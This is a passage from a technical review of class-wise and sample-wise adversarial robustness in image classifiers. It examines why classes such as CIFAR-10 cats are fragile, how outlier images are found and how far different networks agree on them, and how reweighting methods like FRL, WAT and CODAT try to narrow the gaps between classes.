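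Rossolini describes the regions that PGD finds as extremely narrow, which fits their probability better than their angular width. On ImageNet, a draw with κ = 56 lies roughly 82 degrees from the attack's direction, and a quarter of such draws still cause errors. Random noise rarely lands in the region because an ImageNet input has about 150,000 pixel values, and in that many dimensions almost all random directions are within a fraction of a degree of perpendicular to the attack's direction.

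He also compared these error rates with softmax confidence on the unaltered image. At κ = 5, close to pure noise, the high-risk images mostly had low confidence, and confident predictions were largely stable. At κ = 50, many confident predictions failed too. This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who found that softmax confidence was a poor estimate of the probability of surviving noise. Confidence can identify images at risk from noise even when it doesn't match that probability, but it is a poor guide to worst-case robustness, which the GREAT Score uses it to estimate.

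Neither Rossolini nor Wang and colleagues report results by class. If networks were linear, p would rise with critical ε, so noise and attacks would mostly identify the same classes as fragile. The different positions of frogs and airplanes suggest that the two rankings don't always match, but the noise results come from one network and the attack results from others. Running both tests on each class with the same model would show how well a noise-based profile can substitute for a worst-case one.

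## Theories of why some classes are weaker

The same CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats, are repeatedly weak across different networks and attacks, although every class has the same number of images. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that photographs of cats may vary more than photographs of automobiles, and training for robustness may improve results on the more uniform class by worsening them on the more varied one. The other is that cats may resemble dogs and deer so much that a small change to an image is enough to change the predicted class.

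### A wide class and a compact class

Xu and colleagues prove a theorem about spread for an artificial problem with two equally common classes. Each image is a list of d values drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on +η in the first class and −η in the second. The first class (the wide class) has a larger standard deviation than the second (the compact class). The classifier is linear, and an attacker can change each value by at most ε, which is smaller than η.

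The theorem compares two ideal classifiers. The standard classifier has the lowest average error on unaltered images, and the robust classifier has the lowest average error under attack. On unaltered images, the standard classifier makes more errors on the wide class than on the compact class. The robust classifier makes even more errors on the wide class and fewer on the compact class.

The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Let the wide class have mean +1 and standard deviation 1, and the compact class mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. The classifier answers "wide" if x is above a threshold t, so the error rates are

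wide: Φ(t − 1)  
compact: Φ(−2(t + 1)).

The average error is lowest where the two bell curves cross, at t ≈ −0.17. The wide class then has an error rate of 12% and the compact class 5%.

If an attacker can shift every input by up to 0.5 towards the other class, the effect is the same as moving the two means to +0.5 and −0.5. At the old threshold, the compact class's curve is now twice as high as the wide one's. Raising the threshold by 0.01 therefore correctly classifies about 0.6% more of the compact class and misclassifies only 0.3% more of the wide class. Overall accuracy under attack keeps improving until t reaches about 0.12.

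These are the error rates for three thresholds, each the best for a different training radius. The attack at test time is always 0.5.

| Training radius | Threshold | Wide, unaltered | Compact, unaltered | Wide, attacked | Compact, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 12% | 5% | 25% | 25% | 25.3% |
| 0.25 | −0.04 | 15% | 3% | 29% | 18% | 23.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 19% | 1% | 35% | 11% | 23.0% |

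Training at the full radius lowers the average error under attack by only 2.3 points, but it opens a gap of 24 points between the classes. With the standard threshold, the two classes have almost equal errors under attack, but this is a coincidence of these numbers. If both classes had the same spread, the best threshold would be 0 at every radius and neither class would be at a disadvantage.

The proof contains a small error, the claim that the classifier's intercept (−t here) stays positive under robust training. In this example, it falls from 0.17 to −0.12. The theorem still holds because it requires only that the intercept fall, which it always does.

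*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) uses a similar pair of classes to show that fairness and robustness require moving the decision boundary in opposite directions. In the example, a threshold of −0.33 gives both classes an error rate of 9% on unaltered inputs. But moving the threshold there from its standard value takes it further from the robust threshold and raises the average error under attack to 28.6%.

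### Where the theorem and real networks differ

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does hurt the harder classes more. In Xu and colleagues' ResNet-18, accuracy on unaltered images fell far more for cats than for automobiles. But the theorem also implies that accuracy on unaltered images should rise for the easier class, and it rose for none of the ten classes. On attacked images, robust training lowers accuracy for the wide class in the example, but raises it from 0% for every CIFAR-10 class.

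The likely reason is that the linear classifier in the theorem can only shift its boundary, while a network can also learn different features. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) includes a toy example in which some features separate the classes by more than the attacker can undo and others by less. The best robust classifier ignores the second kind. Both classes have the same spread, and the boundary shifts only if one class is more common. That shift can't explain why the cat class is weaker in CIFAR-10, where the classes are equally common.

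### The effect of the training radius

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested how the gap between classes depends on the radius used in adversarial training. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at four radii and attacked them at 16/255 and 20/255. These are the robust accuracies of a ResNet-50 under single-step FGSM at 16/255:

| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All classes |
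|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Cats and deer lose robustness as the radius grows, while ships gain 28 points. This is the best match between the spread account and a real network, because the weak classes get worse, like the wide class in the example, rather than just gaining less than the others.

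The evidence is weaker under stronger attacks. With 20-step PGD, the ResNet-50's average robust accuracy rises from 3.3% to 23.9% between the smallest and largest training radius, and the standard deviation across classes rises from about 2.6 to 12.4 points. But the standard deviation divided by the average falls from 0.79 to 0.52. The network trained at 4/255 classifies few images correctly under PGD at 16/255, so its accuracy is similar across classes mainly because it is very low for almost all of them.

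Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem for linear classifiers and two normally distributed classes. It states that the variance of class robust accuracy always rises with the training radius, up to the radius of the test attack. This is too strong. Suppose that the attacker in the one-dimensional example can shift inputs by 0.8 at test time:

| Training radius | Wide, attacked | Compact, attacked | Gap |
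|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 47.6% | 12.0 points |
| 0.25 | 40.5% | 37.5% | 3.0 points |
| 0.5 | 46.8% | 26.2% | 20.6 points |

The standard classifier is less robust on the compact class because so many of that class's inputs are just close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. A little robust training corrects this, but more of it makes the other class the weaker one. The gap in robustness between the two classes can therefore shrink and then grow as robust training increases.

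Ma and colleagues, in explaining their result, consider two classes of equal spread, one of which is more vulnerable. By symmetry, two equally common classes with the same spread must have equal error rates, so this difference can only come from unequal class frequencies. For a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10, the explanation has to rely on unequal spread.

### Classes that are close together

The closeness account begins with pairs of classes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derive a limit on ρ, the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest change of label. For two equally common classes and a linear classifier with an intercept of 0,

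ρ ≤ ½ ‖m₁ − m₂‖₂ + 2MR,

where m₁ and m₂ are the average images of the two classes, M is an upper limit on the length of an image and R is the classifier's error rate. The distance between the average images measures how distinguishable the classes are. If it is small, no accurate linear classifier can be robust, however it is trained.

One example uses tiny images of a single line, in which vertical lines have a slightly brighter background than horizontal ones. A linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the brightness, but a faint change to the background then flips the label. In a four-pixel image with a background of ±0.05, a change of length 0.1 is enough. A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line instead. It is just as accurate, but flipping its label takes a change of length 0.71.

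Fawzi and colleagues also tested support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on two pairs of real classes. They scaled every image to length 1 and searched for the smallest change that flipped the label:

| Measure | Digits 4 and 5 | Airplanes and automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Half the distance between the average images | 0.14 | 0.06 |
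| ρ, linear classifier | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| ρ, most robust nonlinear classifier | 0.32 | 0.06 |

The closer pair is more fragile, as the closeness account predicts, but two pairs are little evidence. The theorem itself doesn't predict this order. The linear classifiers had training errors of 4.8% on the digits and 14.5% on the photographs, so the full limit is about 0.24 for the digits and 0.35 for the photographs, even though the photographs are the more fragile pair. The limit also applies to the average over both classes, so it doesn't show which of the two is weaker.

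### The number of classes

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves a limit on the robustness of any classifier. The proof assumes that a smooth generator produces the images from a list z of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. Smooth means that a small change to z makes only a small change to the image.

With K equally common classes, a change to z of length s can alter the label of at least this share of images:

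1 − K · Φ(−a − s), where a = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/K).

For s = 1, the share is 68% with two classes, 89% with ten, 96% with 100 and 98% with 1,000. If z has 100 numbers, its typical length is about 10, so a change of size 1 is about a tenth of that. The share rises because more classes mean smaller regions, and a smaller region has a larger fraction of its contents near the border.

This helps explain why a network may be less robust on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but not why cats are weaker than automobiles. The limit for each class depends only on how common the class is, so it is the same for every class in a balanced dataset such as CIFAR-10. In an unbalanced dataset, rarer classes have a tighter limit. At s = 1, at least 92% of the images are vulnerable in a class that makes up 5% of the dataset, compared with at least 74% in a class that makes up 40%.

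### Predicting the wrong answer from distances

If closeness matters, the distances between classes should predict where an attack sends its images. Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this with four measures of distance:

- t-SNE distance: the distance between class centres after the t-SNE method has compressed the data to two dimensions.
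- Euclidean distance: the straight-line distance between class centres in the full feature space.
- Euclidean cosine distance: the Euclidean distance multiplied by a factor that depends on the angle between the centres.
- Hopping distance: the number of steps needed to get from an image to the other class by moving between nearest neighbours.

They convert the distances into probabilities for each wrong answer, with closer classes more likely, and add these up over all the true classes. They call the classes with the highest totals "susceptible". The word is misleading because it refers to the classes that attacked images are mistaken for, not the classes whose own images are misclassified most.

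Pan and colleagues used only FGSM attacks. Hopping distance made the wrong answers most predictable for all four networks, and choosing four susceptible classes gave the best results:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Success with four classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 98% | 55.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 89% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 82% | 99.9% |
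| CIFAR-10, simplified ImageNet network | 72% | 94.4% |

The success rate appears to be the share of misclassified images whose wrong label is one of the four. If wrong labels were spread evenly over ten classes, the rate for any four would be 40%, so the results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are only moderately better than chance. Pan and colleagues attribute the low MNIST score to the digits being well separated, which leaves almost every class open to attack.

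The distances may not explain the impressive CIFAR-10 scores. Large FGSM changes can push most images into a few classes, much as noise made one network label many images "frog". Listing the four most common wrong answers might then score equally well, but Pan and colleagues don't report that comparison.

They also define a "forbidden distance" beyond which an attack supposedly can't move an image. Their evidence is that the average distance images moved under attack stayed below this limit, which doesn't rule out that some individual images moved further.

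### Testing spread against closeness

*DAFA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested the two theories against each other by training one robust classifier on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four vehicle classes. The cat images were the same both times, but cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first classifier and the highest in the second. If cats were weak only because cat images vary, they probably would not go from last to first when the other classes change.

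A second experiment paired birds with deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. As the distance grew, birds became easier to classify and the gap in accuracy between the two classes shrank. Across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy was higher for classes with a greater average distance to the others, but had no clear relation to a class's variance.

That last comparison is partly circular. Lee and colleagues measured the distances inside a robust network, which may place two classes close together because it confuses them. The experiment with cats avoids this problem and is more convincing.

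Spread and closeness are compatible explanations, because the gap between the classes' error rates depends on how large the spread is compared with the distance between the classes. Lee and colleagues prove, for nearly the same pair of normal distributions that Xu and colleagues used, that moving the classes apart reduces the gap. In the one-dimensional example, adding one unit between the means exactly cancels an attack of 0.5, which lowers the error rates under attack from 35% and 11% to 12% and 5%.

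The two accounts still make different predictions:

| Question | Spread | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Which class is weak? | The one with the most varied images | The one with the nearest neighbours |
| What do its images become? | Any more compact class | The nearest class |
| Does it attract images of other classes? | Less after robust training, because its region shrinks | Yes, from its neighbours |
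| Do models agree on the order? | Yes, if they learn features with similar spreads | Yes, if they learn features with similar distances |

Closeness between classes better explains the wrong answers, since the cat images that Tian and colleagues attacked were most often misclassified as dogs. But the distance between cats and dogs is the same in both directions, so it can't explain on its own why cats were about half as robust as dogs in Xu and colleagues' network. The two classes could differ in spread, or cats could have more close neighbours.

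The evidence is mixed on whether images from other classes are often misclassified as weak ones. Few were misclassified as the weak classes in Medi and colleagues' networks, as the spread account predicts. But "cat" received the most such errors under attack, which fits the closeness account better.

### Data or training?

Benz and colleagues found similar class patterns across network designs and training settings, which suggests that the weakness lies in the data. The order of the classes also changes little between standard and adversarial training. In Xu and colleagues' results, the four classes with the highest error rates on unaltered images in the standard network are also the four weakest under attack in the adversarially trained one.

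The same cats can be the weakest or the strongest class depending on what else is in the dataset, so a class's own images don't fully explain its weakness. Training also matters. In Ma and colleagues' ResNet-50, the gap between ships and cats grew from 22 to 55 points as the training radius increased, although the images stayed the same. The order of classes changed too, with horses more robust than ships at 4/255 but less robust at every larger radius. Training methods that take class distances into account can also raise the weakest class's score.

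When classes differ greatly, as cats and automobiles do, the data seem to determine which classes are at risk, while training determines how large the gaps in robustness become. When classes are more evenly separated, training may also determine their order of robustness. That would fit the results for the MNIST networks, whose relative robustness varies from digit to digit.

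## Outlier images and whether different models share them

Within a class, a few images usually have a much lower critical ε than the rest, and here too the cause could be the data or the training. If it is the image itself, a person may be able to spot the problem, and other models should be fragile on the same image. If it is the training, retraining the model may make that image robust and a different one fragile.

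### Two ways to identify an outlier

The simplest rule takes a fixed share of each class, such as the 1% of images with the lowest critical ε. It works for any distribution, but it flags ten images in a class of 1,000 even if none of them is unusual. The alternative is to measure how far an image lies from its class median on a log scale:

z = ln(ε\* / class median) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of ln(ε\*) within the class.

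In a class with a median critical ε of 0.05 and an s of 0.5, an image with a critical ε of 0.01 has z = ln(0.2)/0.5, or −3.2. In a log-normal distribution, about 0.06% of images lie that low, so a class of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average.

Without the logarithm, a rule that requires two standard deviations could never flag a fragile image in this class. On the ordinary scale, the class has a mean of 0.057 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The image at 0.01 is only 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and even an image at 0 would be only 1.9 below.

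Both rules compare an image with its own class, because Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that robustness differs between most pairs of digits. Another weakness of the log-scale rule is that a few extreme images can inflate s so much that the rule misses them. Dividing the distance between the upper and lower quartiles of ln(ε\*) by 1.35 gives an estimate of s that is less sensitive to extreme images.

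The expected count of "fewer than one" is a reason to look at the image, but it is not a reliable probability. On one of the MNIST networks that Bosman, Berger and colleagues verified, critical ε had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038 on training images. A log-normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has an s of about 0.5, as in the example, and a median of 0.064. The least robust of the 95 images had a recorded critical ε of 0.003, so its true value was below 0.005 unless a query timed out. A value below 0.005 has a z below −5, and a log-normal distribution would produce one about once in seven million images.

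The log-normal curve probably underestimates the number of fragile images. It falls to zero as ε approaches zero, so it predicts almost no images right next to the decision boundary. But the same network misclassifies about 4% of images, which are on the wrong side of the boundary, and others could be just barely on the right side. So z is better for ranking images than for calculating how rare they are.

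### Extreme values that come from the measurement

Whether to believe an extreme value depends on where it came from:

| Recorded value | From an attack | From a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Proven, since the attack found a misclassified image that close | Possibly a time-out |
| Very high | Possibly a failed search | Proven, since no misclassified image exists within that radius |

A list of "most robust images" from an attack therefore includes images on which the attack failed, and some of those may be ordinary or even fragile. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out that stronger attacks reduce this problem but usually take more computing time. A sensible compromise is to run a fast attack on every image, then a stronger one from several starting points on the images with the highest distances. If the distances drop sharply,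 the first attack had failed on those images.

When a verifier computes the critical ε for each image, the low values are the doubtful ones. On one road-sign network trained with PGD, a time-out or crash left the critical ε uncertain for 85% of the test images. The images with the lowest values on such a network would largely be the ones that are hard to verify.

Even a proven distance isn't enough to show that an image is an outlier, because that also depends on the other images. Proving that an image is in the lowest 5% of its class requires an upper bound on its distance that is no higher than the lower bounds for at least 95% of the class.

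### How far networks agree

Bosman, Berger and colleagues tested whether the same images were fragile in different networks. For each of the 66 pairs among their 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, they calculated the rank correlation between the two networks' critical ε values on the images both classified correctly.

| Rank correlation | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pairs | 0.55 | 0.39 |
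| Highest pair | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Lowest pair | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Correlations tended to be higher between networks of similar design. Two networks that differ mainly in the width of their layers had a correlation of 0.82. The network with the highest median robustness had the lowest average correlation with the others, at 0.25 on test images.

Agreement was nearly always lower on test images, falling from 0.74 to 0.27 for one pair. The article reports one exception, but its published coefficients show five pairs that agreed more on test images, by 0.01 to 0.08. With fewer than 100 images per pair, each coefficient has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so these exceptions may be due to chance.

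Bosman, Berger and colleagues suggest that training makes networks' robustness more similar on the images they all learned from than on new ones. A list of fragile training images may therefore transfer between networks better than a list of fragile test images.

As a rough model, an image's position in each network is the sum of two parts, one shared by all networks and one specific to that network. If the parts are independent and each has the same variance in every network, the correlation between two networks equals the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. The image would then account for about 40% of the variance on test images and 55% on training images.

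The two networks share fewer outliers than these figures suggest. If their rankings are related in the same way as two normally distributed variables, then with a correlation of 0.39, about 19% of the images in one network's lowest 5% would also be in the other's lowest 5%. The overlap would be 29% with a correlation of 0.55 and 5% with no correlation, so most outliers for one network would not be outliers for the other.

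These correlations also pool all ten digits. A digit that is fragile in every network raises the correlation even if the networks disagree completely about which of its images are weakest. Agreement on images of the same digit may be lower, but 100 images include only about ten of each digit, too few to measure it.

Two networks can also be equally fragile on an image but make different mistakes. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that the adversarial examples for one image often led to different wrong classes in different networks. Conversely, one altered image may fool two networks whose critical ε values are far apart.

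### Predicting fragile images for an unseen model

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, asked whether information from some models can identify images that are fragile for another. They call an image attackable for a model if the smallest successful change is below a strict threshold, and robust if it is above a much larger one. They call an image universally attackable or universally robust if the label holds for every model in a set.

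They used four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three of them (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) supplied the training data for a detector, and the fourth, a WideResNet, served as the unseen target. The detector works in three steps:

1. Each of the three known models converts the image into its internal representation, the list of numbers that it normally uses to choose a class.
2. For each model, a small network with one hidden layer estimates from this representation the probability that the image is attackable. Raina and Gales trained these small networks on 10,000 images, with distances from FGSM.
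3. The detector averages the three probabilities.

Raina and Gales tested the detector on new images as well as the new target model. They first measured distances with FGSM, using thresholds of 0.05 for attackable images and 0.39 for robust ones, and then with PGD, using thresholds of 0.03 and 0.10. They compared the detector with a method that uses only the models' confidence and treats low confidence as a sign that an image is attackable.

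They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that really are attackable) and recall (the share of attackable images that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. These are the scores for images that are attackable, or robust, for all four models:

| Images to find | Dataset | Target's own confidence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable under FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
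| Attackable under FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Attackable under PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.777 |
| Attackable under PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.871 | 0.893 |
| Robust under FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Robust under FGSM | CIFAR-100 | 0.074 | 0.565 |
| Robust under PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| Robust under PGD | CIFAR-100 | 0.006 | 0.233 |

The detector beat confidence in every row, but only slightly for attackable images. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because F1 rises with the share of attackable images. If half of all images are attackable, flagging every image scores 0.67. When the task was to find every CIFAR-10 image attackable for the target, including those on which the other models withstand attack, the detector (0.683) was no better than the average confidence of the known models (0.693).

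For CIFAR-10 images that were attackable for the WideResNet but for none of the other three models, every method scored 0.010 or less, and two scored 0.006. Each score is the best over all possible cut-offs, including the one that flags every image. If a share p of the images belongs to this group, flagging every image scores 2p/(1 + p), so a best score of 0.006 means that at most about 0.3% of the images were attackable for the WideResNet alone. This suggests that the models share fragile images, but the same result would occur if just one of the other models were attackable on nearly every image.

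The results for robust images are more doubtful. FGSM is a weak attack, so an image that withstands it at 0.39 may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack of the same size. Even the PGD threshold of 0.10 is about three times the radius at which Xu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had 0% accuracy. If both studies use the same pixel scale, most of the images that Raina and Gales call robust probably have adversarial examples within the threshold that the attack failed to find.

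Raina and Gales found that FGSM and PGD ranked images similarly, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.95, and argue from this that the choice of attack hardly matters. But both attacks follow the gradient of the same loss, so they may fail on the same images. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that either attack's estimate is close to the true critical ε.

### The same network with a different seed

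Networks with different designs might be expected to disagree, so a harder test is to train the same design several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* did this with ten small residual networks for MNIST and ten for a NASA dataset of Mars photographs, where the task is to recognise frost.

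All ten MNIST networks reached about 99.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. For each network, the researchers ran a verifier on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per query, and counted the images it proved robust. They also compared the count on the first 50 images with the count on the other 50, to see whether a seed that produced a high count on one half also did so on the other.

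| Dataset | Radius | Average share proven | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

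On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst seed reached 83 points. A robust accuracy or a class score at a fixed radius, if taken from one training run, could therefore reflect the seed more than the design or the training method.

The 29-point spread is less dramatic when expressed as a distance. Around a radius of 0.007, the average share proven falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in the radius. A 29-point spread would therefore be expected if changing the seed typically shifted all critical ε values by about 0.001, or 14% of the radius. The high correlation between the two halves fits this, because a network that did well on one half also did well on the other.

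If changing the seed mostly shifts the whole distribution, the outlier rules described above are safer than a fixed cut-off. Multiplying every critical ε by 0.86 changes how many images fall below 0.007, but not any image's rank or z.

The Mars results are harder to interpret. At 0.0006, the spread is 5.9 points, only slightly more than the 4.9 points expected if each image independently had a 62% chance of a proof. Much of the spread may therefore be noise from using only 100 images. The correlation of 0.31 comes from only ten networks and is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8.

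The study also counts proofs, so a time-out lowers a network's score just as an adversarial example does, and some seeds may produce networks that are harder to verify rather than more fragile. Because the study doesn't compare individual images across seeds, it is unclear whether the same images stay in the low tail after retraining. A profile from one run therefore doesn't show which images are inherently difficult.

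### What the outliers turn out to be

To find out what unusual images look like, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ranked the images of four datasets by how well they represent their class. They used five measures:

- Adversarial distance: how far an attack must change the image to alter its label.
- Retraining: how much the output changes when the model trains further on data without the image.
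- Agreement: how similar the outputs of several different models are.
- Confidence: how confident those models are on average.
- Private training: how much privacy protection a model can have during training and still classify the image correctly. The protection adds noise that keeps the model from memorising individual images.

The five rankings were strongly correlated. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial distance correlated especially well with retraining, perhaps because both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. On ImageNet, it correlated best with confidence and agreement between models.

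Carlini and colleagues also checked the rankings against human judgement. They showed 400 people random grids of nine images from one class and asked for either the best or the worst example, collecting judgements on more than 100,000 images. People tended to pick low-ranked images as the worst. On MNIST, 25% of the choices for "worst" came from the tenth of images with the lowest adversarial distance, compared with 10% expected by chance. So the low tail contains odd-looking images, but most of the images people chose as the worst came from elsewhere in the ranking.

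The researchers found mislabelled images in the low tail, such as a digit labelled 3 that looks like a 9, and ambiguous ones, such as Fashion-MNIST "shirts" that could equally be T-shirts or dresses. They call an image a memorised exception if models classify it confidently even though it lies close to the boundary and private training fails on it. About 10% of the 5,000 training images with the lowest adversarial distance met this definition.

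Confidence alone can't find such images. On MNIST, models gave most images a probability of at least 0.999, even those with a wrong label.

MNIST includes some 1s with serifs, which private training tends to miss because there are so few of them. Yet many of these images are well represented according to the other measures, including adversarial distance. A model can learn a small, distinctive group of images well, with those images far from any decision boundary. Inspecting only the images with the lowest critical ε would therefore miss some rare variants.

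An image can also be typical and still fragile. The models classified the digit 1 with very high confidence, yet small changes were enough to turn many 1s into other digits. A single cut-off for the whole dataset would flag many ordinary 1s, which is another reason to compare images within a class. Low contrast may have a similar effect, as it seemed to in Han and colleagues' noise experiments.

Carlini and colleagues report that the rankings stayed much the same when they changed the models' design, which suggests more agreement between models than the correlations for the 12 MNIST networks do. The two findings are compatible because a ranking of a whole dataset can look stable at its extremes even if the order of most images varies. Several of the five measures also average over many models, which removes much of what is specific to any one model.

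### Inspecting a low tail

These findings suggest a procedure for finding out why a class has fragile images. The numbers are for a class with 1,000 test images, as in CIFAR-10.

1. Measure the distances with a strong minimum-norm attack and rank the images within the class.
2. Repeat this on about five networks, some with different seeds and some with different designs, and average each image's rank. If two single networks correlate at 0.39, the averages of two groups of five should correlate at about 0.76, according to the Spearman-Brown formula for combining measurements.
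3. Take the 20 images with the lowest average rank. Keep a separate list of images that are low in only one network, since the cause there is more likely to be that network.
4. Add the images that most of the networks misclassify. A mislabelled test image will often be in this group, because a good model gives it the correct class, which then counts as an error. Mislabelled training images are more likely to be in the low tail, because the model may have memorised the wrong label.
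5. Mix these images with an equal number of random ones from the class. Ask several people to name the class of each image without seeing its label or knowing which group it came from. The random images show how often people hesitate over ordinary ones.
6. Compare the answers with the label and with the wrong class that the attack reached.

The last comparison helps to separate the causes:

| What people answer | Likely cause | Next step |
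|---|---|---|
| They agree on a different class, often the one the attack reached | Wrong label | Correct the label |
| They disagree with one another | Ambiguous image | Allow several labels, or report these images separately |
| They agree with the label but find the image unusual | Atypical image | Collect more images like it |
| They agree with the label and see nothing unusual | Closeness to a boundary | Examine the model, and consider giving such images more weight in retraining |

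If people hesitate over eight of the 20 fragile images but only one of the 20 random ones, ambiguity explains a good part of the tail. If they hesitate equally often over both groups, the images themselves are probably not the cause of the fragility.

Removing ambiguous images from a test set raises a class's robust accuracy without making the model more robust, and the increase is largest for the classes with the most ambiguous images. Anyone who removes such images should report the scores with and without them.

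## Retraining guided by class and sample profiles

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss over all images, so a change that makes cats less robust can still lower the loss if automobiles gain more. Researchers have tried to correct this by changing each class's weight in the average, the size of the attacks used in training, or the labels the network learns from. Some methods make similar adjustments for individual images.

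The one-dimensional example of a wide and a compact class shows how such a correction can raise the average error. After robust training, the error rates under attack were 35% for the wide class and 11% for the compact class. If every error on the wide class counts double, the best threshold moves from 0.12 to −0.17 and both classes have an error rate of 25%. The wide class's error rate falls by 10 points, the compact class's rises by 14, and the average rises from 23.0% to 25.2%. The average had to rise because the original threshold minimised it. The effect is less predictable in networks, and some of the methods improve both the weakest class and the average.

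### More weight for weak classes

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), by Xu and colleagues, starts from a network that is already adversarially trained. It tries to keep each class's error no more than τ above the average, where τ is 5 or 7 percentage points, and treats ordinary error and boundary error separately. Training repeats three steps:

1. Measure both errors for every class on 300 validation images per class.
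2. Update a multiplier for each class k and each kind of error: φ_k ← φ_k + α · (error of class k − average error − τ).
3. Train the network further, giving the errors of class k extra weight in proportion to φ_k.

On a PreAct ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, this lowered the highest ordinary error of any class from 33.8% to 22.5%, but the highest boundary error only from 55.9% to 54.2%. To find out why, Xu and colleagues raised the weight of the boundary error for deer to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes. The boundary error fell, but the network misclassified more unaltered deer, which offset much of the improvement.

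Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT* (worst-class adversarial training), concentrate on the class with the highest loss. After each epoch, meaning one pass through the training images, their method measures the loss of every class on validation images and sets the next weights:

w_k is proportional to exp( η · sum of class k's validation losses so far ).

An extra entry, k = 0, stands for the average over all classes. If η is 0.1 and the loss is always 1.5 on cats and 0.5 on automobiles, cats have 2.7 times the weight of automobiles after 10 epochs and 7.4 times after 20. The ratio shrinks only when the loss on cats is lower than the loss on automobiles.

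Li and Liu prove a limit on the worst-class loss, but the limit doesn't apply to any single network. They take the lowest loss each class reaches in any epoch, and the limit applies to the highest of these values. If the loss on cats is 0.2 in one epoch and 0.8 in the next, and the loss on dogs is the reverse, the highest of these values is 0.2, although the network from each epoch has a loss of 0.8 on one class.

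They also show how hard it is to choose weights by hand. In a test with TRADES on CIFAR-10, they raised the weight of the weakest class from 0.05 to 0.15 and report that worst-class robust accuracy grew by 23.1% while the average fell by 0.09%. However, an equal share among ten classes would be 0.1, so part of that gain came from correcting a starting weight that was below an equal share. When they raised the weight further, to 0.25, both accuracies fell.

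Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, replace the gradual updates with a formula. Their method, CODAT, takes all sets of weights within a fixed distance of equal weighting and uses the set that gives the highest loss. If R_k is the loss on class k, R̄ the mean over the K classes and s their standard deviation, the weights are

w_k = (1/K) · ( 1 + √η · (R_k − R̄) / s ),

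where η limits the distance from equal weights. Using these weights is the same as minimising R̄ + √η · s, the mean loss plus a penalty for differences between classes.

With ten classes and η = 0.25, a class whose loss is two standard deviations above the mean gets a weight of 0.2, twice its equal share. A class 1.5 standard deviations below the mean gets 0.025. If a class is more than two standard deviations below, its weight is negative, so training can reduce the weighted loss by making that class worse. With ten classes, weights can't be negative if η is at most 1/9, but Zhi and colleagues say only that they typically choose a value below 1.

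Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, use a similar idea in their method, FAAL. For each batch, FAAL attacks the images, solves a small optimisation problem to find the worst class weights within a set distance of equal weighting, and then updates the network. It calculates the weights from how far the strongest wrong class scores above the correct one, because the usual loss measures differences between classes poorly. They report that FAAL needs only two epochs to correct an existing robust network, without lowering its overall accuracy.

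### Different training radii for different classes

Because weights alone barely reduced the boundary error, Xu and colleagues also gave each class its own training radius:

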